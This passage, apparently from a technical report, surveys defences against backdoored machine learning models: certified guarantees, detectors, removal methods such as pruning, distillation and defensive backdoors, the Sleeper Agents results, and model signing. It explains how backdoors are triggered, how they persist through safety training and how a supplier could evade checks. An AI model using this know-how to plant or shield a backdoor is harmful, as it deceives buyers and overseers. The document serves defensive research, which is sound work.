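Unlike the buyer of a finished model, the owner of a training set can search the examples, leave out a suspicious source, retrain, and compare the two models. How useful these checks are depends largely on whether the owner already knows the trigger.

The advantage is large when the trigger is known. Suppose the bank discovers that applications with an odd combination of values are always approved. It can search its training records for that combination and see which vendor supplied them. If no single record stands out, it can retrain without half of its vendors and test the trigger again. Each retraining halves the number of suspects, so four are enough to find one poisoned vendor among 16. The bank then has the evidence from outside the model that a suspicious pattern alone could not provide, although the vendor may have passed on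 the poison unknowingly.

Someone searching the data without knowing the trigger has no obvious target, especially if the trigger is a concept. In a demonstration by AISLE, the trigger was the project that the code belonged to, which the model recognised from file paths and coding style. The trigger may not even be in the data. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who used optimised training text to teach a model responses to prompts that the text never contained.

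Retraining without a source has a similar limitation. The original and retrained models will agree on nearly all ordinary inputs whether or not the source was poisoned, so the bank would still need an input with the trigger to see a backdoor's effect. It could compare the models' weights or activations, as auditors do with a model and its base, but most differences would come from the source's legitimate content.

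The comparison becomes more useful if the bank keeps both models running. Suppose it trains two classifiers on records from unrelated vendors and has staff review any application on which they disagree. If only one vendor's data was poisoned, the attacker's application would probably get two different answers, but the scheme fails if the attacker supplied both vendors. It also produces false alarms. If each classifier is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of applications, or 9,500 out of 100,000. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce this number.

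An owner can also divide the data at random, without knowing its sources. If a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, each of five random parts will have about 50, fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Some guarantees against a bounded number of poisoned examples come from training a separate model on each part and combining the models' predictions by vote. But with five parts, each model is trained on only a fifth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

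All of these checks require training more than once. The bank's classifier has only a few thousand weights, so in an afternoon the bank could retrain it once for each vendor, leaving out that vendor's data. The software company could perhaps repeat its fine-tuning a few times, but it could not repeat the base model's pretraining, and it doesn't have the data for that anyway. Even the base model's developer could not afford to repeat pretraining once for each of the millions of websites in its dataset.

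## Mathematical guarantees and what they cover

A mathematical guarantee can cover every input of a certain kind, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Researchers call a method "certified" if it comes with such a guarantee. The word can mislead buyers, because certified methods protect different things against different attackers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" claims can create risks. For a buyer worried about backdoors, it matters most whether a guarantee still holds when the supplier is the attacker.

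### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier's answers steadier by adding random noise to its input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The user makes many copies of each input and adds to every value a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.

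Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every altered input within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

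Suppose σ is 0.5, and a classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a picture "stop" and 10% "speed limit". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the picture has 32 × 32 colour pixels with values between 0 and 1, an attacker could change each of the 3,072 values by 0.011, or almost three of the usual 256 brightness levels, without changing the answer. But a white sticker of 3 × 3 pixels on a black area changes 27 values by 1, a distance of 5.2, so the guarantee does not cover it.

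The user must estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three p_A is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 1.37. A radius of 5.2 with the same noise would require p_A to be within about 10⁻²⁵ of 1, which no feasible sample could establish. More noise would increase the radius but also obscure the picture.

The guarantee holds whoever trained the classifier, because the proof makes no assumptions about the classifier. However, it guarantees only that an answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. In deployment, the user sees only the altered picture, so they calculate the radius around that picture. If a sticker makes the classifier answer "speed limit" even through noise, the altered picture gets a large radius for "speed limit". The certificate is useful only if its radius is larger than the change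 the trigger made, because the original picture would then have received the same answer.

### Adding noise to neutralise a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* applies the same idea to models that give a score between −1 and 1. The user averages the score over many noisy copies of the input. For any two inputs x and y, the averaged scores h̃ satisfy

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖,

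where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs and e√2 is about 3.84. This holds even if the supplier built the model to deceive.

Suppose every field in the bank's loan applications runs from 0 to 1, and a trigger moves an application by a distance of at most 0.1. Noise with σ = 1.6 then limits the change in the score to at most 0.24. But that noise is larger than each field's range, so it would make most applications unrecognisable. Even with the smallest possible constant, about 0.8 instead of 3.84, the bank would need noise with σ equal to about a third of each field's range for the same limit.

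The theorem also guarantees that the average error rises by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of fields and L is the fastest rate at which the correct score changes with the input. This bound assumes that inputs are spread evenly over some region, but real loan applications are not. The bank could instead measure the averaged model's accuracy on its own data. By the paper's formula, estimating one averaged score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 runs of the model. That is feasible for a small classifier but not for a language model with billions of weights.

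The defence works only if the user knows a limit on how far the trigger changes the input. A supplier who knows the noise level σ can choose a trigger that makes a larger change than the noise covers. If the change is large enough, the noise needed to neutralise the backdoor would also make the model useless on clean inputs. For some triggers there is no change to measure. Someone who writes a whole loan application has no original to compare it with, and a trigger such as a date does not alter the input.

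The buyer cannot avoid these drawbacks by certifying the delivered model itself. If a supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in perfectly robust classifiers, any efficient check that passed the clean classifiers would also pass the backdoored ones, even though a small alteration to any input could change the backdoored classifiers' answers. Averaging over noise avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the new, averaged model.

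### Training on separate partitions

Other guarantees limit what poisoned training data can do. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into parts, train a separate model on each, and take a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding one example does not move the others. Each added example therefore affects only one part and can change at most one vote.

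Suppose 250 models classify a traffic sign, and 180 vote "stop", 40 vote "speed limit" and 30 vote for other signs. "Stop" leads by 140 votes. Inserting one poisoned example can switch at most one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead by two. After 69 such changes "stop" still leads by 111 to 109, and after 70 the two are tied. In the version that *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes, a tie goes to whichever class comes first in the list, so the answer is safe against 69 inserted examples, or 70 if "stop" comes before "speed limit". Altering an existing example is equivalent to deleting one and inserting another, which can affect two parts, so the limit for altered examples is about 35.

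This protection depends heavily on the task. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted training images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images, they could do so against only nine. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each example to train several models in a planned pattern.

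There may not be much room for further improvement. Under the lethal dose conjecture, if an accurate model needs at least n clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, partition methods that use the most data-efficient training already come within a constant factor of this limit. A bank with 100,000 loan records, whose classifier needs 400 of them, could then tolerate poisoned records in the low hundreds, give or take that factor.

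Voting is much less suited to large language models. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant their backdoor. To guarantee a vote against 250 insertions, the winning answer must lead by more than 500 votes, so a developer would need at least 501 models even if they all agreed. Each model would learn from only about one five-hundredth of the text. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as labels, which generally rules out long programs.

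*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that partition guarantees cover backdoors only if the trigger does not work on models trained without the poison. Under the guarantee, the vote on an input with the trigger is the same as it would have been after clean training. If a pattern also fools clean models, as natural trojans do, the guaranteed vote is wrong.

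*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) removes this condition for small triggers. It guarantees that an answer stays the same even if an attacker changes up to R training examples and moves the input by up to a fixed distance. One version combines partitions with noise at the time of use. It treats the vote as a random choice among N models, at most R of which can be affected by R changes. With 100 models and ten changes, the chosen model is unaffected at least 90% of the time, and the noise protects its answer against small changes to the input.

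Another version of this method caps each example's influence during training and adds noise to each weight update. The user has to train many models to estimate the probabilities in the guarantee. The paper reports tests of both versions only on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and it acknowledges that such guarantees can reduce accuracy.

These training guarantees all assume that whoever runs the training is honest. A supplier could claim to have trained 250 models on separate parts of the data and deliver 250 models that share a backdoor. The guarantee protects the supplier from its data sources, but a buyer who cannot verify the training has no such protection from the supplier.

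### A certified backdoor detector

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presented the first backdoor detector with a guarantee, for image classifiers whose training the attacker fully controls. The detector relies on the fact that a practical trigger usually still works after some noise is added. If the trigger also changes an image only slightly, the region where the classifier gives the attacker's answer must extend close to ordinary images.

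The detector takes one image from each class, adds noise to it many times, and records how often the classifier gives each label. For each label, it averages these shares over the images, then takes the largest average. With four classes, a clean classifier mostly gives noisy copies their original label, so each average is about 0.25. If noise pushes 30% of the copies from the other three classes into the attacker's class, while copies from that class keep their label, the average for the attacker's class is (3 × 0.3 + 1)/4, or about 0.48. The tester trains a few clean models on a small set of trusted images and calculates the same figure for each to decide how high a figure is suspicious.

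A backdoor is certain to raise the alarm if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Δ is the largest distance the trigger moves any of the chosen images, s is the alarm threshold, and π is the lowest share of noisy copies on which the trigger still works. With σ = 0.5, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the detector catches every backdoor with Δ below 0.95. If π is only 0.70, the limit falls to 0.39.

Xiang and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by small random patterns. The patterns changed images by at most 0.75, and the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time.

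| Images | Backdoors detected | Backdoors the guarantee covered | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The method also has a probabilistic limit on false alarms, which holds if the tester's own clean models tend to score at least as high as clean models trained on more data. It does not cover backdoors with several triggers or several target classes.

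This guarantee is compatible with the theorems on undetectable backdoors, because the signature-based backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* does not meet the detector's condition. Noise destroys a digital signature, so π is close to zero. The paper mentions a variant that withstands noise, but only if the trigger changes the input by much more than the noise does, which makes Δ too large. A buyer does not know Δ or π for a hidden backdoor, so passing the detector rules out only small triggers that withstand noise. Later work on certified defenses has focused on training and prediction. The literature review in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* covers many such methods but no successor to this detector.

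### Cryptographic certificates

A supplier may want to prove that a model meets a standard without revealing the model's weights. It first publishes a commitment, which hides the weights but prevents the supplier from switching to another model later. It then gives an auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else. For example, the supplier can prove that the model classified 99% of an audit dataset correctly.

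*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model's certified accuracy on audit data may mean little for other data. A supplier who knows the audit data before committing to a model can prepare one that does well on those examples and badly elsewhere. In one attack, a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit data scored under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, and standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not expose the manipulation. Most of the experiments used decision trees, though preliminary ones suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too.

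Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable. Some of these schemes allow audits on public datasets, which any supplier can study in advance. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes a way to certify how well a model will do on new data. It assumes that the training data are authentic and explicitly excludes cases where the supplier forges them.

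To fix this, the supplier must commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh examples and asks for the proof. Suppose the standard allows an error rate of t. The auditor accepts a measured error of up to t + δ and concludes that the true error is at most t + 2δ. The chance of accepting a model with a higher true error is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.07%. If the standard is 5%, the auditor accepts a measured error of up to 7% and concludes that the true error is at most 9%. The auditor needs new examples for each audit because the supplier sees the old ones.

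The repaired certificate holds even if the supplier is dishonest, but it covers only the classifier's average behavior on ordinary inputs. A classifier with a rare backdoor trigger would therefore pass the audit, and the certificate would still be correct.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves that a fixed network has a stated property for every input in a stated region. The verification tool needs white-box access. It calculates the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, and checks whether all the possible outputs satisfy the property.

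These ranges are often too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the network adds the two. Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so adding their ranges gives an upper bound of 2. Treating positive and negative x separately shows that one unit is zero in each case, so the sum is at most 1. The winning tool in the 2026 international verification competition combines range calculations with this kind of splitting. The number of cases can double with every unit the tool splits, which is why large networks are difficult to verify.

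The table shows some of the tasks that the tools attempted, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Weights | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
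| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The difficulty depends on more than the number of weights. The image generators are large but have only five inputs, and some VGG-16 tasks changed a single pixel. The transformers, which use the same general design as language models, had only two or three layers. The tools had to prove that changing every value by up to one brightness level would not alter the answer.

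None of the competition's networks was a large language model. The coding model in ProjectDiscovery's demonstration has about 50 times as many weights as VGG-16 and 100,000 times as many as these transformers. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. They also note that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a deployed network may behave differently from what was proved when an output is extremely close to the limit.

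### What "backdoor-free" would require

Certifying a model as backdoor-free requires proving that no trigger produces any payload in any setting. A verification tool would need a specified region containing every input the model can receive, including dates, tool results and text added by a chat template. It would also need a rule that separates proper answers from payloads for all of those inputs. If the bank had such a rule for loans, it could use the rule instead of the classifier. Nobody has such a rule for the programs that a coding model writes.

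Such a proof would establish that certain harmful behaviour never occurs, which is what the buyer needs, but many clean models would fail to meet this standard because they contain natural trojans. Even a successful proof would not show whether anyone planted a backdoor, since honest and dishonest training can produce the same weights.

Researchers can prove narrower statements. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) used a tool to look for proofs that no 3 × 3 pixel patch, placed at the same position on every image, makes a network give a chosen label. They tested it on small, clean networks that read handwritten digits. In 455 of 510 tasks, the tool proved that no such patch worked on every image in a selected set of up to 100.

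The tool also tests for patches that work on only 90% of images. It draws five images at random and tries to prove that no single patch works on all five. A 90% patch would work on all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so if one existed, the proof could succeed for at most 41% of such sets. A much higher success rate rules out such a patch, with a small chance of error. This test ruled out 90% patches for all ten labels in three of six networks, and for nine labels in a fourth. In another of the clean networks, the tool found patches that worked at least 80% of the time for two labels. The method does not cover triggers that vary from image to image.

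For language models, *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) lets a publisher prove that an adapter lacks one precisely defined kind of hidden channel, but the proof does not cover other kinds of backdoor.

The bank could ask for proof of a specific property, such as "the classifier refuses every application whose debts exceed a set limit, whatever the other fields contain". Verification tools already handle similar if-then properties for networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. With a few thousand weights and a few dozen fields, the bank's classifier is about the size of the smaller competition networks. A proof would show that no trigger, known or unknown, could make the classifier approve an application over the debt limit, even if the supplier were dishonest.

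If the classifier had a backdoor that approved some of these applications, the statement would be false and a sound tool could not prove it. The tool might also fail to find the trigger, since that could require forging a signature, and it would then run out of time without a proof. The bank could refuse any classifier for which the proof fails, but it would also reject some clean ones. The guarantee would not cover applications with debts below the limit, so a backdoor could still approve those.

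## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can also treat every outside model as suspect and alter it so that any backdoor stops working. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* called for research on such defences, which its theorems do not rule out. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare the idea to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

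The comparison holds only if the treatment does little damage to a clean model, since most treated models will probably be clean. The treatment must also cost less than training a replacement, or the buyer might as well discard the suspect model. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) adds that cleaning a model may be impossible if the buyer can only query it. If the bank's supplier hosts the classifier, the bank cannot change the weights, but it can still use a few of the methods below that need only queries.

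### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean examples, but this often fails because training may not change the weights that produce the backdoor. Suppose one unit responds only to the trigger. Its output is zero on clean examples, so the gradient for the weights that carry its output onwards is also zero, and training doesn't change them. Most backdoors share some units with ordinary behaviour, so fine-tuning disturbs them to some extent, but the clean examples don't penalise the payload. This fits the earlier results in which agents kept their backdoors through thousands of clean examples.

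Selective amnesia, a more forceful method from the TrojAI programme, first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both its normal skill and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples, which restore the skill but contain nothing that would restore the backdoor.

Pruning removes units from the network. A common version runs the model on clean examples and removes the units that respond least, since a unit that is idle on ordinary inputs may serve only to respond to the trigger. Fine-pruning adds fine-tuning afterwards to recover lost accuracy. Pruning takes little compute, but idle units may handle rare legitimate inputs, and an attacker can train the backdoor into units that the model needs for ordinary work.

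*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026) describes a method that chooses the units to remove more carefully. It searches for tokens that make a language model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, then removes the units most involved. In six open models, removing 0.1% of the units cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms (a rate of 70% would fall below 3.5%) and kept 97% of ordinary performance on average. The search depends on the trigger unlocking harmful answers, so it would find little if the backdoor instead added a weakness to harmless code.

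### Distillation and adversarial training

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the suspect model, the teacher. The bank could send its own past applications to the supplier's classifier, record the answers and train a new classifier to reproduce them. If none of the applications contains the trigger, the student is not trained on the payload. The bank needs only query access to the supplier's classifier, but it has to pay for training, and the student may be less accurate than the teacher.

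The student needs to start from weights other than the suspect's, or it will have the backdoor from the beginning. A student with a different base model is safer still, because subliminal learning can pass traits between models that share a base. Distillation also copies the payload whenever the trigger occurs in the inputs, which might happen if the trigger is a natural combination of features.

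Adversarial training combines a search for failures with training to correct them. It looks for weights w that

minimise the average of max J(x + z, y) over changes z with ‖z‖ ≤ r.

For each training example x, the program runs the same gradient search that testers use, then trains the model to give the correct answer y on the altered input. With a search of ten steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation. The method removes a backdoor only if the search gets close enough to the trigger. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (*Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, 2026) point out that the method protects only against the kinds of attack the developer anticipated.

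### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known test of these methods on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (January 2024). They planted backdoors and then applied the safety training that developers commonly used at the time: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones) and adversarial training. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of the backdoors persisted through all three, and they were most persistent in the largest models.

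Adversarial training has sometimes taught backdoored models to recognise their triggers more precisely, without removing the backdoor. This can happen if a backdoor also responds to inputs that resemble its trigger. Testers find some of these inputs and train the model to behave well on them, so the model learns to respond only to the exact trigger. The testers' measurements then improve, although the attacker's trigger still works.

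The experiments showed that a buyer can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor. They did not include methods designed to remove backdoors, several of which have appeared since.

### TrojAI's removal rounds

The TrojAI programme added removal to its aims in 2022. NIST gave each competitor's program a model without saying whether it had a backdoor, sometimes with a little data, and then tested the treated model on clean and triggered inputs. The programme combined the two results in a score called fidelity:

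fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀

S₀ and S₁ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies on clean inputs. If a treatment cuts attack success from 97% to 10% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, the fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85.

Reese and colleagues give these results for one round of image classifiers:

| Treatment | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models |
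|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the model's activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Pruning damaged the clean models badly, so a buyer who pruned every model would ruin many clean ones. The other two treatments use a second network that runs alongside the classifier. The team trained that network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few buyers could assemble such a collection.

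Language models were harder to clean. In late 2024 the best entry on the public leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52. That score may overstate how well it worked, because the formula sets the attack term to 1 for a clean model, so a program that did nothing would average 0.5 on an equal mix of clean and backdoored models. Two other entries left the models scoring about 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

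Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They conclude that treatment can reduce the threat but that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

### Planting a backdoor to remove another

In some recent methods, the defender adds a backdoor and then trains the model to forget it, hoping that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Huang and colleagues at ServiceNow tested this in August 2026 on agents built from a Qwen model with eight billion weights. They first planted a backdoor to represent the attacker's. Without using any knowledge of it, they planted a defensive backdoor with a different trigger and response. They then trained the model to behave normally when the defensive trigger appeared.

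Planting the defensive backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived fully or in part, or its trigger produced the defensive backdoor's response instead. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names or two languages. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot deliberately match its type, but could try several.

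The final step removed most of the survivors. The team compared two ways of doing it:

- When the model learned to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger were absent, the original's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.
- When the model learned to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

Training the model to ignore the trigger lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. Without this training, the model completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks, so the loss is noticeable.

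An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four, adding a defensive backdoor erased only 36% of the attacker's backdoors. Making the model then forget the defensive backdoor still reduced the original backdoors' success rate to below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) use a similar method and report an attack success rate of about 1% with clean accuracy of about 99%. They also wanted to keep developers' ownership marks. Simply reversing the training on the added data destroyed these marks, so they developed a gentler method that preserves them. This helps the developer but is a problem for the buyer, because an attacker's backdoor built in the same way as a mark might survive too.

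### Answering one query through others

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal works for some tasks, even if the supplier built the model to deceive. Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, so that it keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for 15% of sums, scattered at random. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks for three sums:

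1. 20 + 57, which gives 77.
2. 30 − 57, which gives 73 modulo 100.
3. 77 + 73, which gives 50 modulo 100.

All three answers are right at least about 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers gives the right result. Tampering with the program's answer to 20 + 30 does not matter, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

The same idea works for a model whose correct scores are close to a linear function of n input fields. To score an application x*, the user draws two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*. Each of them, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, so the supplier could not corrupt many such answers without spoiling the model's measured accuracy. If the inputs are 8 and 10 units from x* and score 0.42 and 0.40, extending the line back to x* gives

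(10 × 0.42 − 8 × 0.40)/2 = 0.50.

The user repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the answers, so a few corrupted answers have no effect. A user who instead adds noise to x* when running the model queries only nearby points, and an attacker can corrupt the answers at all of them.

Small errors grow when the user extends the line. In the example, an error of 0.01 at the nearer point changes the result by 0.05. The basic theorem guarantees a score within δ of the right one if the model and the true scores are both within δ/(20n) of the linear function on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of fields. With 30 fields and δ = 0.06, they must be within 0.0001 of it. The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes, which loan applications are not.

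The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n. But a bank with thousands of past loans could fit a linear rule itself. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to polynomials, where errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

A stronger result holds when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the function is a sum of a few patterns, each with a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees are one example. A backdoor on rare inputs cannot hide a pattern with a substantial weight, so the user can find these patterns by querying the suspect model. The user then estimates their weights from trusted data and builds a new model from the patterns and weights. The probability of getting any particular new model is almost the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

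All these guarantees require a task where the correct answer for one input can be worked out from the correct answers for random other inputs. Nobody knows a rule for doing this when the task is recognising photographs or writing programs. A neural network of any design would be covered if it were trained on a nearly linear task. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day work on practical models.

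### Testable sanitisation

Work from 2026 replaces the assumption about the task with a test of the model. Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, start from the share of inputs that lie close to a different answer:

B(r) = P(some change z with ‖z‖ ≤ r gives f(x + z) ≠ f(x))

Suppose a classifier refuses 40% of applications, and its supplier can turn any refusal into an approval with a change of size r. Then B(r) is at least 40%. Accidental weaknesses also raise B(r), so the method treats them like backdoors.

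The algorithm can query the classifier and has a sample of real inputs. It must either reject the classifier or return a new one that mostly agrees with the original and has a small B(r). The definition requires it to accept any classifier whose B(r) is already small, so it cannot reject everything. Undetectable backdoors do not defeat this method, because the guarantee applies to the new classifier and the algorithm never has to decide whether the original was backdoored.

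According to Lange and colleagues, the method works for any distribution of inputs, but the distance r it can protect shrinks by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input values. If a loan classifier with 25 fields was stable against changes of 0.1, the new classifier might be stable only against changes of 0.02. For a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, the factor is about 55. A loss of this size is unavoidable without further assumptions about the data.

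Lange and colleagues avoid the loss by assuming that the inputs follow a bell curve. A buyer can use their algorithm as a form of distillation, by labelling fresh random inputs with the suspect classifier and learning a replacement from them. Small changes to an input rarely affect the replacement's output, even if the original was fragile. The running time is about d to the power K²/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where K measures how fast B(r) may grow with r and ε is the extra error allowed. With 30 fields, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm would take about 30¹⁰⁰ steps, so the result is purely theoretical for now.

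Both results cover only triggers that change an input slightly, which excludes phrases and dates.

### Measuring success without the trigger

A buyer who does not know the trigger cannot calculate S₁ or the fidelity score, and tests on ordinary inputs show little more than how much the treatment reduced the model's performance on those inputs.

The buyer could check a removal method by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model, treating the copy and testing whether that backdoor still works, but the result can mislead. In the ServiceNow experiments, the known backdoor's success rate fell to 2% or less in all 40 runs, but the original backdoor's rate stayed at 5% or more in five of them. A defender who could test only the known backdoor would have counted those five models as clean.

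A trigger success rate below 5% may also be too high. If an agent's responses vary independently and the trigger works 5% of the time, an attacker who can present it 45 times has a 90% chance of at least one success. Forty-five attempts are realistic when the trigger is in the text of web pages that a coding agent reads often.

Huang and colleagues also examined the middle layers of a treated model that now behaved normally when it received the original trigger, and they still found traces of the trigger there. The traces suggest that the treatment changed the model's response to the trigger without completely removing what the model had learned about it. The team did not test whether further training could bring the backdoor back.

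Removal can lower a buyer's risk even if the buyer never learns whether the model has a backdoor. Suppose the software company puts the chance of a backdoor in a stranger's model at 10%, and the treatment fails on 5 backdoors in 40. The chance of a working backdoor then falls to about 1.25%, assuming the stranger's backdoor is as easy to remove as the researchers' were. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports that methods that work on traditional backdoors have clear limits on conditional ones. A model with a conditional backdoor behaves much like a clean model while it is in its original state. Huang and colleagues cite other 2026 work on backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning, in which the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction as ordinary training. If the treatment had no effect on such a backdoor, the company's risk would still be 10%.

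## Signatures, records and proof of where a model came from

Since no test or treatment of a finished model rules out every backdoor, a buyer may also want evidence of the model's provenance, meaning who made it, from what data and by what steps. Signatures and component lists are easy to produce and increasingly common, but proof of the training process is much harder to obtain.

### Hashes and signatures

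A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, which changes if even one weight in a model changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a buyer can treat files with matching hashes as identical.

A digital signature can link a file to its publisher, which a hash alone cannot do. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

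The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works as follows:

1. The publisher computes the hash of every file in the package, such as the weights and configuration files.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.
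3. The buyer checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also adopted the standard.

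### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the holder of a particular key signed them. It does not show what the signer trained, or whether the signer trained the model at all. For example, NVIDIA illustrates its signed catalogue with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature lets a buyer confirm that NVIDIA published the files, but it cannot show what Meta did during training.

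A signature does not show that a model is free of backdoors. A model trained on secure infrastructure can still learn a backdoor from poisoned data, and the supplier would then sign it in good faith. A dishonest supplier can also knowingly sign a backdoored model. Google (2025) therefore made too strong a claim when it wrote that, if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, signing a model during training and checking it at every later step guarantees that users can trust it.

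Signatures protect against tampering after signing. An intruder on a hosting platform could alter a model's weights but could not produce the publisher's signature for the altered file. But the buyer must have the publisher's public key. The OpenSSF standard accepts keys that people create for themselves, so an impostor's package can pass if the buyer checks it against the impostor's key.

If the bank's supplier signs the classifier, it cannot later deny having delivered those exact weights, which would help the bank in a dispute over a backdoor. A stranger's signature on the edited coding model would help the software company less, because it would show only that the same anonymous person signed each version.

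### Component lists

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, which lets its users check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on the minimum contents of such a list for an AI system. These include the hash of each model, the earlier model it was fine-tuned from, and the origin and hash of each dataset. The group says that a list is not enough by itself to secure the supply chain.

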